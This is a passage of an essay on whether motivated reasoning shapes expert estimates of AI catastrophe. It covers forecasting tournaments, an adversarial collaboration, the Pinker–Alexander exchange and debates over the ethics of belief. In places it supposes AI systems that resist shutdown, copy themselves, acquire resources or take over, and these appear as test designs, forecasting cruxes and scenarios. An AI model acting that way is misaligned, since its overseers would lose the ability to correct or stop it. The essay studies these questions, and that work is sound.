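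The researchers could then randomly give experts a reason to want one result. Suppose an AI company is about to test whether a new model resists being shut down. Several hundred experts read the same description of the test, and a coin toss decides whether each will receive $200 if the model complies or if it resists. They then estimate the chance that it will resist, and can earn a little more for accuracy. Any reliable difference between the two groups' estimates must come from the $200 payment. Some experts might hedge by shifting their estimates away from the result that would earn them $200, which would hide part of any wishful thinking, so the researchers should also measure the experts' attitudes to risk.

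Such a study would need far more people than Field's. If experts' estimates had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, the study would need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a seven-point gap, roughly the size of the debaters' gap. For a four-point gap, it would need about 600 in each.

The researchers could test whether beliefs shape wishes by telling a random half of the experts the result of the shutdown test and then asking everyone when humanity should build AGI. A safety fellowship with too many good applicants could test the effect of social circle by choosing among the borderline ones at random. If the borderline applicants who got in were more pessimistic a year later than those who didn't, the fellowship must have caused the difference, since the selection was random. That still wouldn't show whether the fellows had learned better arguments or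 adopted their new colleagues' opinions.

A wish for $200 is much weaker than a wish to survive or to see one's life's work succeed, so a small effect in this study wouldn't rule out a large effect from stronger wishes. Researchers can't assign those stronger wishes at random, but they can track them over time. They could add a question about wishes to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys experts repeatedly, and see whether wishes tend to change before or after beliefs about risk.

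## What forecasting tournaments and structured debates show

The experts in these surveys mostly answered alone and gained nothing by being right. In forecasting tournaments and structured debates, people work on the questions for weeks, argue with opponents and can win rewards for accuracy. If experts disagree about AI catastrophe only because they answered hastily or had never heard the other side, their estimates should move closer together in these settings.

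### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 superforecasters and 89 specialists in AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and specialists then discussed their forecasts in separate groups, before the organisers merged the groups and everyone debated and forecast again. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 for decades, so on such questions the organisers rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers. They also gave prizes for good explanations.

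The two groups ended far apart on AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give these medians for 2100:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

Dividing the second row by the first gives a rough estimate of the chance that an AI catastrophe, if one happened, would kill everyone. It is about 18% for superforecasters and about 25% for AI experts. The medians may come from different people, so these figures are imprecise, but the two groups seem to disagree mostly about whether AI will cause a catastrophe at all.

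Months of discussion barely changed either side's views. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, say this would be puzzling if participants had weighed the evidence as Bayes' rule requires. They suggest that people instead looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on distant questions, where no result would soon prove them wrong. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These believers also overestimated how worried other participants were about the long run.

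Someone who thinks the danger begins with superhuman AI in the 2040s has reason to be calm about 2024 and alarmed about 2100. They may also overestimate how worried other people are simply because most of their friends are worried. To apply the same test to optimists, we would need to know whether the most confident sceptics overestimated how many people agreed with them.

Critics also noted that the tournament's background material on AI listed seven earlier estimates of the risk, four of them exactly 5%, so participants may have anchored on that number. Anchoring would pull high and low estimates together, so it doesn't easily explain why the groups differed and may have hidden a larger gap. But it does cast doubt on the estimates themselves. When the organisers surveyed the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% with one version of the question and 1 in 15 million with another,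 which used different examples and asked for odds.

Recruitment may explain part of the gap. About 42% of the specialists had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The debate was also sometimes poor. One participant, Peter McCluskey, admitted that spending so much time on a rationality forum had made it easy to forget that intelligent people might dismiss recent AI progress as hype, and so arrived unprepared to argue with them.

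### How the forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. The figures below, from the institute's summary of that review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, are the probabilities the groups gave to the outcomes that occurred.

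| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions. If the results were independent, we could multiply the ratios and conclude that the experts' forecasts made the four results about 65 times as likely as the superforecasters' forecasts did. But all four resulted from rapid progress in language models, so anyone surprised by one would probably be surprised by the others. The experts' real advantage is therefore closer to the ratio for a single question, which was between two and four.

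Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about green technology, and the experts were more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000.

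Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. They easily beat educated members of the public, but their typical member did no better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's.

Forecasters' short-run accuracy was almost unrelated to their views on long-run risk, so neither optimists nor pessimists can claim that the better forecasters agree with them. However, many of the 38 questions were about energy or weapons, and skill at those may be weak evidence of understanding AI.

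### Whether the errors look like wishful thinking

Almost everyone wants cheap clean hydrogen, so expecting it too soon looks like wishful thinking. People's hopes for AI are harder to identify. Someone who fears extinction would be relieved by slow progress, so they might underestimate AI progress out of wishful thinking. That explanation wouldn't fit someone waiting for a cure for cancer, who would find slow progress disappointing.

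The superforecasters saw much less danger in AI than the experts did, yet they underestimated its progress more. If fear of AI had caused the underestimates, we might expect the experts to have made the larger ones. The result counts against wishful thinking as the main explanation, but not decisively, because the experts also knew more about AI, and that knowledge could have outweighed a stronger wish for slow progress.

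A habit of expecting little change would explain why superforecasters underestimated AI progress, but not why they overestimated progress in green technology. Enthusiasm for their own fields might explain why specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters in both areas. That enthusiasm would have made their forecasts more accurate for AI and less accurate for hydrogen, even if they knew no more than the superforecasters about either. These explanations are hard to separate because the review compared forecasts with results, but not with what each person had hoped for.

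The short-range questions may also be a poor test for wishful thinking, because people seem to be less optimistic when they will soon learn the answer.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

In April and May 2023 the Institute tried again with fewer people and more time. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament, and 11 "concerned" experts whom they expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. To find the concerned experts, they first asked for names from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or yearly world output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

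The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. For eight weeks the participants argued on an online forum and held regular one-to-one video calls, in which each person had to summarise the other's views. The sceptics also read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why AI might make this the most important century in history, and most of them questioned outside experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

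| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4–55% |

At the end, the most worried sceptic still gave a lower estimate than the least worried member of the other group.

The sceptics' arguments probably explain little of the fall from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one mentioned rethinking the danger itself, after considering how often other species had died out once humans appeared. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error.

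Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the disagreement. They found moderate evidence against one, that the groups had not engaged with each other's arguments, because participants had spent many hours on the project and could summarise the other side's case well. Another, that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030, explained little, because the answer to even one of the best questions in the study would close only about 5% of the gap on average.

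Differences in long-term expectations explained much more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among sceptics and 88% among concerned participants. But the concerned group's median estimate for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%.

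The fourth explanation was that the two groups had different general worldviews. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group trusted such arguments more, and started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

Sceptics and safety researchers both give dates for an AI takeover that are convenient for them in some way, but the dates alone can't show whether motive influenced them. A sceptic who expects a takeover in 2450 can take the danger seriously without fearing for anyone alive today, but people who think the world changes slowly should expect a late date anyway. Expecting a takeover in 2045 gives a safety researcher a reason to consider their own work urgent, though an early date is also what people should expect if they think intelligence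 gives one species power over another.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued that the concerned group had more at stake, because they may be among the most important people in history if they are right, whereas a superforecaster could raise an estimate from 0.1% to 2% and lose nothing. This is a fair point about status, but a superforecaster's reputation depends on not being carried away by dramatic stories, and raising an estimate twentyfold after reading a series of essays might damage it.

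Another reader suggested that the concerned group might rely on long arguments because of their position, not their temperament. A sceptic can point out that nothing like this has ever happened, but anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why the future will be different. The explanation may still be wrong, since long arguments about the future usually fail, but because one is required, a preference for long arguments is only weak evidence of bias.

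Because the two groups did not converge, Rosenberg and colleagues ask how far "non-epistemic factors", meaning influences other than evidence and argument, shape beliefs about AI risk. They cite Kunda's work on motivated reasoning but did not test for it. Their most suggestive finding is that both groups said they would change their estimates considerably if their own peers changed theirs by 2030. They think the more likely explanation is that participants would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of surprising new evidence, though conformity could also explain the finding. Either way, an argument from the other camp may have little effect on a group until it persuades one of the group's own members.

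### What would change their minds

A crux is a question whose answer would change someone's view of a larger question. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, most of which would have an answer by 2030.

To show how much a good crux can achieve, Rosenberg and colleagues describe a concerned participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. This person thinks there is a 20% chance of an answer that would lower their estimate to 6.2%. Any other answer would raise it to 29.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two possible estimates average to the present one:

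0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%.

The possible changes in the estimate, weighted by their probabilities, have to balance out, because someone who expected the answer to make them less worried on average would have reason to be less worried already. The less likely answer therefore changes the estimate more, lowering it by 18.8 points, while the more likely one raises it by 4.7.

By Bayes' rule, the probability of the reassuring answer is 0.2 × 0.062/0.25, or about 5%, if a catastrophe is coming, and 0.2 × 0.938/0.75, or about 25%, if it isn't. The reassuring answer is therefore five times as likely if no catastrophe is coming. Even so, learning the answer, whichever it was, would on average remove only about 5% of the person's uncertainty, measured as entropy.

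In the matching example, a sceptic starts at 1%. A different question has a 20% chance of an alarming answer, which would raise the sceptic's estimate to 3.37%. Otherwise, the estimate falls to 0.41%. In both examples, the more likely answer leaves people slightly more convinced of what they already think. If both questions get their more likely answers, the gap between these two people will grow from 24 points to more than 29, even though each has reasoned perfectly.

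One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who wanted real demonstrations instead of theory, while a negative result would reassure the concerned group, since years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing. Most other cruxes mattered mainly to one side. The concerned group cared most about alignment research, and the sceptics about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power.

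People who name in advance what would change their minds are harder to accuse of motivated reasoning, because they give up some freedom to explain away unwelcome evidence. But their promises can't be tested until these questions resolve in 2030, when researchers can check whether participants change their estimates as much as they said they would.

### Minds that changed in an hour

Arguments at a Harvard event in March 2026 changed people's p(doom) more in about an hour than those in the tournament or the collaboration did. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a 13-minute talk. The physicist Greg Kestin then raised counterarguments in a longer conversation with him, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares 89 people's answers from before and after the event.

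The median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. This overstates the change, because 54 people stayed in the same band, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each band, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
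| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The groups had started with similar estimates, so distance from the other side doesn't explain why newcomers changed more. The simplest explanation is that the arguments were new to them. People who have heard an argument many times should already have factored it into their estimates, and most participants in the collaboration probably knew the main arguments before it began. If so, their failure to converge is less puzzling and can be explained without motivated reasoning.

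Newcomers may also have been more willing to agree with a speaker they had just heard, although the survey was anonymous. They became more worried and more confident, even though the only invited speaker argued for one side and co-wrote the study. The apparent reversal among experts comes from only two people. A similar event with a persuasive optimist would show whether newcomers move towards the view of whichever speaker they hear.

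### How the expert panel changed its forecasts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in 2025, can show how forecasters respond to events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the panel had 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. The median expert expected AI to assist in 18% of US work hours by 2030, about four times the level at the time, and gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Mathematicians had solved only one of these seven famous problems. The top quarter of experts put the chance for 2040 at 81% and the bottom quarter at 30% (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

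Bazir reports that the panel's figure for 2030 was 20%. Motive doesn't easily explain the experts' disagreement, since most people would have welcomed a solution to a famous problem. Someone who fears AI might have hoped a solution would take longer, but these forecasts don't show how many panellists felt that way.

The panel raised its expectations in the spring of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports panellists' forecasts of when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defines AGI as affordable AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave this agreement an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, assuming it happens, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters gave the same probability and a median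 year of 2047.

Together, the superforecasters' medians imply roughly a 40% chance by 2047. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave only 13% by 2070, according to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. Part of the difference comes from the 2022 question's definition, which required AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or transform the world just as deeply. The two sets of forecasts may also have come from different superforecasters.

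In 2025 and again in 2026, the same 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters were more sceptical but moved further, which we would not expect from people protecting a reassuring belief.

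On one measure, superforecasters now expected faster progress than experts. METR tracks the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks take a human expert. The median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. For the end of 2026, the median forecast was 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3.4 hours among experts. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so AI had nearly reached both forecasts with more than seven months of the year left.

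But people can come to expect more powerful AI without becoming more pessimistic about it. In the same survey, about 70% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public. Optimists may find it easy to accept that AI will be powerful if they expect the power to be used well.

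## What a forecaster's motives prove about the forecast

People who disagree about AI risk often end up arguing about each other, as two well-known writers did in a series of open letters in autumn 2026.

### The exchange between Pinker and Alexander

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, doubts that AI will destroy humanity. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, co-wrote "AI 2027", a scenario published in April 2025. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. On 20 September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker on X to a public debate. He complained that Pinker had called people with such fears paranoid, and accused him of saying, or promoting others who said, that they fear AI only because they are male and that their "unconventional lifestyles" make them untrustworthy.

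In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) declined a formal debate, arguing that such debates reward put-downs and reduce a complex issue to two sides. He praised Alexander's integrity, said he had never publicly criticised him, and suggested that Alexander was taking criticism of a claim personally. Pinker still called most doom scenarios "preposterous", but said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

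In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) first replied to Pinker's argument about intelligence. Pinker thinks pessimists treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. He argues that any real system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answered that each generation of GPT models has plainly been more intelligent than the last, and that nobody has a good argument for why progress should stop just below human level.

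Alexander then turned to Pinker's record, which by his account included doubting in 2019 that AI would get much smarter and guessing in 2022 that larger models would keep failing at simple sums. In 2023, Pinker said of AI at the time, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". By the time of the letter, an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Alexander called Pinker stubborn and his public writing on AI "dishonorable".

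In November, Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, examined Alexander's forecasts in return. Alexander had put the chance of human extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three. Pinker also pointed out that "AI 2027" had given 2027, by then about six weeks away, as the most likely year, though he acknowledged that the median dates were later. That year can't be the date for extinction, because the scenario places extinction in 2030. According to *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical review of the exchange, Pinker dismissed Alexander's probabilities as "moods with decimal points". Robbins also noted that both writers think AI is dangerous and should be regulated.

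Much of this is about AI, and readers can judge it without knowing anything about Pinker or Alexander. The charges of paranoia and stubbornness against the two writers matter only to readers who would otherwise take one of them at his word.

### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of treating a claim as true or false because of how someone came to believe it. Suppose a man who is terrified of bridges says a bridge is unsafe. His fear explains why he believes this, but it isn't evidence either way about the bridge, and he would still be right if an inspector found cracks in the supports.

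A financial motive doesn't make an argument about AI wrong. An engineer with $5 million in company shares might argue that a model can't copy itself because it has no access to the files it would need to copy. Anyone who can inspect the system can check whether the model has that access, and the engineer's shares don't affect the answer.

But few people can check an expert's p(doom) in this way. Someone who hears that Evan Hubinger puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10% usually has to decide how far to trust him. They should then ask how likely he would be to say this if the danger were small, and his motives can affect that likelihood.

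### What an expert's word is worth

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk from AI is high. A careful expert says "high" 90% of the time when the risk is high and 10% of the time when it isn't. In 1,000 such cases, the risk would be high in 100, and the expert would say so in 90 of them. The expert would also say "high" in 90 of the other 900. Half of the warnings would be right, so a warning should raise the listener's estimate from 10% to 50%.

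Suppose the risk is high in 100 of 1,000 cases, and an alarmist expert says "high" in 90% of those cases and 60% of the others. The expert would give 90 correct warnings and 540 false ones, so a warning should raise the estimated chance that the risk is high only from 10% to 14%. An expert who always says "high" would give 100 correct warnings and 900 false ones, which leaves the estimate at 10%.

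| Expert | Says "high" when risk is high | Says "high" when it isn't | Listener's estimate after "high" | Listener's estimate after "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1% |
| Alarmist | 90% | 60% | 14% | 3% |
| Complacent | 40% | 10% | 31% | 7% |
| Always says "high" | 100% | 100% | 10% | – |

A biased expert can still be informative, especially when they contradict their bias. The alarmist's warning barely changes the listener's estimate, but their reassurance cuts it by more than two-thirds, while a warning from the complacent expert triples it.

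If an expert would say the risk is high whatever the truth, their saying so is not evidence either way. A listener who raised their estimate from 10% to 50% on this expert's word should return to 10% after learning that the expert always says "high". They should go below 10% only if they have some other reason to, such as finding that the expert warns more often when the risk is low.

Suspicion of bias can greatly weaken testimony. Suppose a listener thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that a seemingly careful expert always says "high". A warning from that expert then raises the listener's estimate of the risk to 35% instead of 50%. If the listener thinks the chance is one in two, the warning raises the estimate only to 16%. Anyone who dislikes a warning can therefore weaken it considerably by raising suspicion about the person who gave it, without proving anything about them.

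### Finding a suspect cause for one's own belief

People can also discover that their own beliefs have suspect causes. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford instead of Harvard. He later noticed that philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept a distinction between statements that are true by definition, such as "all bachelors are unmarried", and statements that are true because of how the world is. Those who studied at Harvard tended to reject the distinction, although they knew the same arguments. Cohen found this disturbing, because having gone to Oxford is no reason to think the distinction is sound.

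In *Irrelevant Influences*, Vavova (2016) calls an influence on a person's belief irrelevant if it has no bearing on whether the belief is true. A debunking argument tries to undermine a belief by pointing to an origin of this kind. *When and Why People Deem Explanations "Debunking"* notes that psychologists use "debunking" more broadly, for attempts to correct unfounded beliefs, such as the belief that the MMR vaccine causes autism.

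Irrelevant influences affect nearly everything people believe, so if they always undermined a belief, hardly any beliefs would be justified. Vavova argues that people should doubt a belief because of such an influence only when the influence is evidence that they have made an error. Other philosophers think she concedes too much or misses the real problem.

Ronald Dworkin thought that people with good reasons for a belief can ignore where it came from, and count themselves lucky to have had the right upbringing. Vavova replies that if you learn a hypnotist made you believe that Portland is the capital of Maine, you should start to doubt that belief, even though the hypnosis has nothing to do with Maine.

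Another response is that the same evidence can rationally support more than one conclusion, so Cohen's belief could be reasonable even though he would have believed the opposite at Harvard. Vavova answers that people can still break their own standards of reasoning, for example through wishful thinking, and that an irrelevant influence can be a sign that they have done so.

Roger White argued in 2010 that irrelevant influences are troubling only because of other things they reveal, such as disagreement. On this view, Cohen should worry because many intelligent philosophers disagree with him, not because he went to Oxford. Vavova thinks unreliability is a separate problem. The difference could matter in a field that sceptics rarely join, because its members might meet no serious disagreement and still have good reason to suspect that the way they formed their views is unreliable.

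A safety researcher might put the chance of catastrophe at 30% but realise they would probably say 5% if they had trained in a different department. If people in that department have never read the arguments for catastrophe, the researcher may have better evidence. If they know the arguments just as well, the researcher is in Cohen's position. It is more worrying if the researcher demands a replication of every reassuring experiment but accepts alarming ones at once, because this breaks a standard the researcher claims to hold.

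An engineer at an AI lab whose estimate of the chance of catastrophe has fallen from 10% to 2% in a year can ask what happened during that year. If the engineer spent it trying to defeat a new method for controlling AI systems and kept failing, the job lowered the estimate by providing evidence. If the engineer learned little about safety but received a large grant of shares, the fall is suspicious. It would be less suspicious if colleagues without shares had lowered their estimates just as much.

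In both cases, the doubt should be proportional to the likely error. Someone who suspects a bias as small as the debaters' should adjust a 10% estimate by one or two percentage points, not abandon it. Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, discusses "gray cases", in which learning about an influence on a belief makes a person worry but doesn't justify giving up the belief. Yarandi argues that the worry can still give the person a practical reason to act.

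### Accusations that every camp can make

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, many people on X claimed that those warning about AI were part of a paid campaign to promote left-wing politics or entrench the largest AI companies. In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, Johnston (2026) replied that industry insiders and political groups were spreading this story for their own motives. Johnston conceded that well-funded groups were also promoting concern about AI risk, and that any powerful interest group deserves scepticism.

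Critics can easily make these accusations because they can find a motive for any estimate. If a company's engineer puts the chance of catastrophe at 2%, a critic can say the engineer is protecting the share price, and if the estimate is 30%, that the engineer is making the product sound powerful. Listeners learn nothing from an allegation of motive if the critic would have made one whatever the estimate was.

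However, this doesn't show that the engineer is unbiased. Both camps may be biased, and if so, listeners should give less weight to what each says and stay closer to their own prior. They can't reasonably discount only the camp they already disagree with.

It also helps to ask what a speaker is in a position to know. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) rejected Coxon's warning that humanity might be gone within five years, but he also objected to false claims about Coxon's career and to an unsupported charge that Coxon was a Democratic operative. Marcus thought Coxon could reliably report what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believed, but that some of Coxon's other claims were speculative or outside Coxon's expertise. A listener can accept this distinction without knowing anything about Coxon's motives.

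### What would make an accusation informative

An accusation of motive is informative if someone has compared people who have the motive with similar people who lack it, and measured how much and in which direction the motive changes their estimates. The direction isn't obvious in advance, because most groups have reasons to favor both higher and lower estimates.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, uses comparisons to test the claim that AI companies invented the fear of extinction for profit. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, more than half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. Dario Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to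 criticise it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

This is good evidence that company profits did not create the fear. It is weaker evidence for Alexander's claim that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, because the survey figures he cites don't compare the two groups. The comparisons also can't rule out other motives. Amodei's 2013 discussion was with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others interested in AI safety, so wanting their respect could already have influenced him.

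Alexander also mentions that Yann LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. This raises the same kind of suspicion, which should be tested the same way. LeCun put the risk below 0.01% in April 2024, while he still worked at Meta, so his view can't have come from running the new company. His job at Meta might have influenced it, but we can't tell from one person's opinion.

If researchers properly measured how much a motive shifts forecasts, listeners could correct a biased forecast instead of dismissing it. Suppose a company gave shares to half of its engineers by lottery, and the recipients then gave odds of catastrophe half as high as the others did. A listener who heard 5% from an engineer with shares could double the odds and get about 9.5%. If a safety fellowship doubled the odds its fellows gave through social pressure alone, a listener could halve the odds of a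 fellow who said 30% and get about 18%. These corrections would remove the effect of only one motive, and the comparison groups might have biases of their own.

In every error that Alexander lists from Pinker's record, AI improved more than Pinker expected. But Alexander chose the examples, and many other people made the same mistake, including the superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament. Pinker's record is therefore a reason to trust him less about the pace of AI progress, but not a sign of a special motive. If the advances in "AI 2027" arrive much later than it predicts, that will likewise be a reason to trust its authors less about dates.

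## Whether the benefits of optimism are reasons to believe

An expert who realises that hope has lowered their estimate of AI risk might defend the lower number instead of correcting it. They could say that believing it lets them sleep, enjoy their children and keep working, and that these benefits are good reasons to believe it. Evidentialists reject this defence because they think only evidence can be a reason for belief. Pragmatists think the benefits of a belief can be reasons too.

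### The shipowner and the agitators

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician W. K. Clifford describes a shipowner about to send emigrants to sea in an old ship that has often needed repairs. He suspects that it needs an expensive overhaul, and the thought makes him unhappy, so he reminds himself that the ship has survived many storms, trusts Providence to protect the families on board, and stops doubting the honesty of the builders. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes it is safe, but it sinks and he collects the insurance.

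Clifford holds the owner guilty of the passengers' deaths because his evidence gave him no right to his belief, and says he would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. Clifford's rule is that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence". Oliveira, in *Clifford, William Kingdon*, calls this a moralised version of evidentialism, since it implies that the owner was morally wrong as well as bad at reasoning.

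Clifford's second story fits pessimists. Agitators on an island accuse members of a religious group of stealing children to teach them its doctrines. They sincerely believe the charge and do all they can to ruin the careers of the people they accuse. A commission then finds that the accused are innocent and that the agitators could easily have discovered this. Clifford condemns the agitators too, and would have done so even if the accused had been guilty. By his rule, a campaigner who has read only alarming headlines about AI has no more right to a firm belief than an executive who has read only reassuring ones.

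The shipowner's argument from past voyages has a counterpart in AI. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, grants that no released model had caused a disaster for society as a whole, but thinks this was mostly because the models were not yet capable enough to seriously challenge the companies' safety tests. He also points out that the heads of the leading companies have spoken openly about the danger. Such a leader is less like the shipowner than like a captain who announces that the ship may sink and sails anyway. That may be worse, but the fault lies in the action, not the belief. Clifford's story better fits the narrower belief that a company will learn to control its systems in time, which Häggström suspects comes partly from a "we can handle it" culture.

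Clifford argues that nobody who already believes one side of a question, or even wants to, can investigate it as fairly as someone in real doubt. This is his answer to the objection that the owner's only mistake was to let the ship sail, since he could have believed it was safe and still had it inspected. The experiments on political data give Clifford some support, because people read figures more accurately when the right answer suited their side.

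### James's conditions

In *The Will to Believe* (1896), the philosopher William James replied that believing truths and avoiding errors are separate aims. Clifford gives priority to avoiding errors. James compared him to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound.

A simple model, which neither of them gave, shows what they disagree about. Suppose a true belief has value *T*, a false one does harm *F*, and suspending judgement has value zero. A person whose credence in a claim is *p* gains on average by believing it if *pT* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, that is, if *p* is above *F*/(*T* + *F*). If a false belief is nine times as bad as a true one is good, people should believe only claims they think more than 90% likely. If the two matter equally, the threshold is 50%. James's point is that evidence cannot determine how much a person should fear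 error.

William James argued that people may let their hopes and fears decide a question only if evidence can't settle it and the choice is live, momentous and forced. Estimates of AI catastrophe meet some of these conditions better than others.

James's rule applies only to a live choice, one where both answers strike the person as real possibilities. Most AI experts see both catastrophe and survival as real possibilities. But Marc Andreessen puts the chance of catastrophe at 0%. If he sees no real possibility of it, he has no right under the rule to change his estimate because of comfort or fear.

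A choice is momentous when the opportunity is rare, the stakes are high, and the decision is irreversible. James's example is an invitation to join an expedition to the North Pole. One person's opinion about human extinction usually isn't momentous, even though extinction would be, and the person can revise that opinion later.

A choice is forced if there is no way to avoid taking a side. James says that "either call my theory true or call it false" is not forced, because the listener can decline to judge. A forecaster has even more freedom, because 3%, 10% and 40% are all definite views rather than refusals to answer. Clifford and James could disagree completely about when to *believe* that AI will kill everyone and still agree that the probability is 10%.

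James might reply that people have to choose what to believe anyway. He measured belief by willingness to act, and a company must either release a model or hold it back. But people can act without settling what will happen. A homeowner buys fire insurance without believing the house will burn down, and a government can restrict AI because a 10% risk is too high. Clifford made the same point when he wrote that people often have a duty to act on probabilities before the evidence justifies belief.

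The remaining condition is that evidence can't settle the question. Nobody can prove today whether an AI catastrophe will happen, but the evidence may still rule out some estimates. Suppose it supports any probability from 5% to 15% and nothing more exact. A follower of James could say that an expert may choose 5% out of hope. This is more reasonable than letting hope overrule the evidence, but the expert still isn't forced to choose a figure, because they can report the whole range. A minister who would act at 15% but not at 5% needs to know that the evidence allows both.

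James recommended a cautious balance on most scientific questions because, in dealing with nature, people are "recorders, not makers, of the truth". He treated separately those beliefs that help make themselves true, such as the trust that wins a friend. His argument therefore gives little support to an expert who lowers their p(doom) for comfort.

### Treating beliefs like actions

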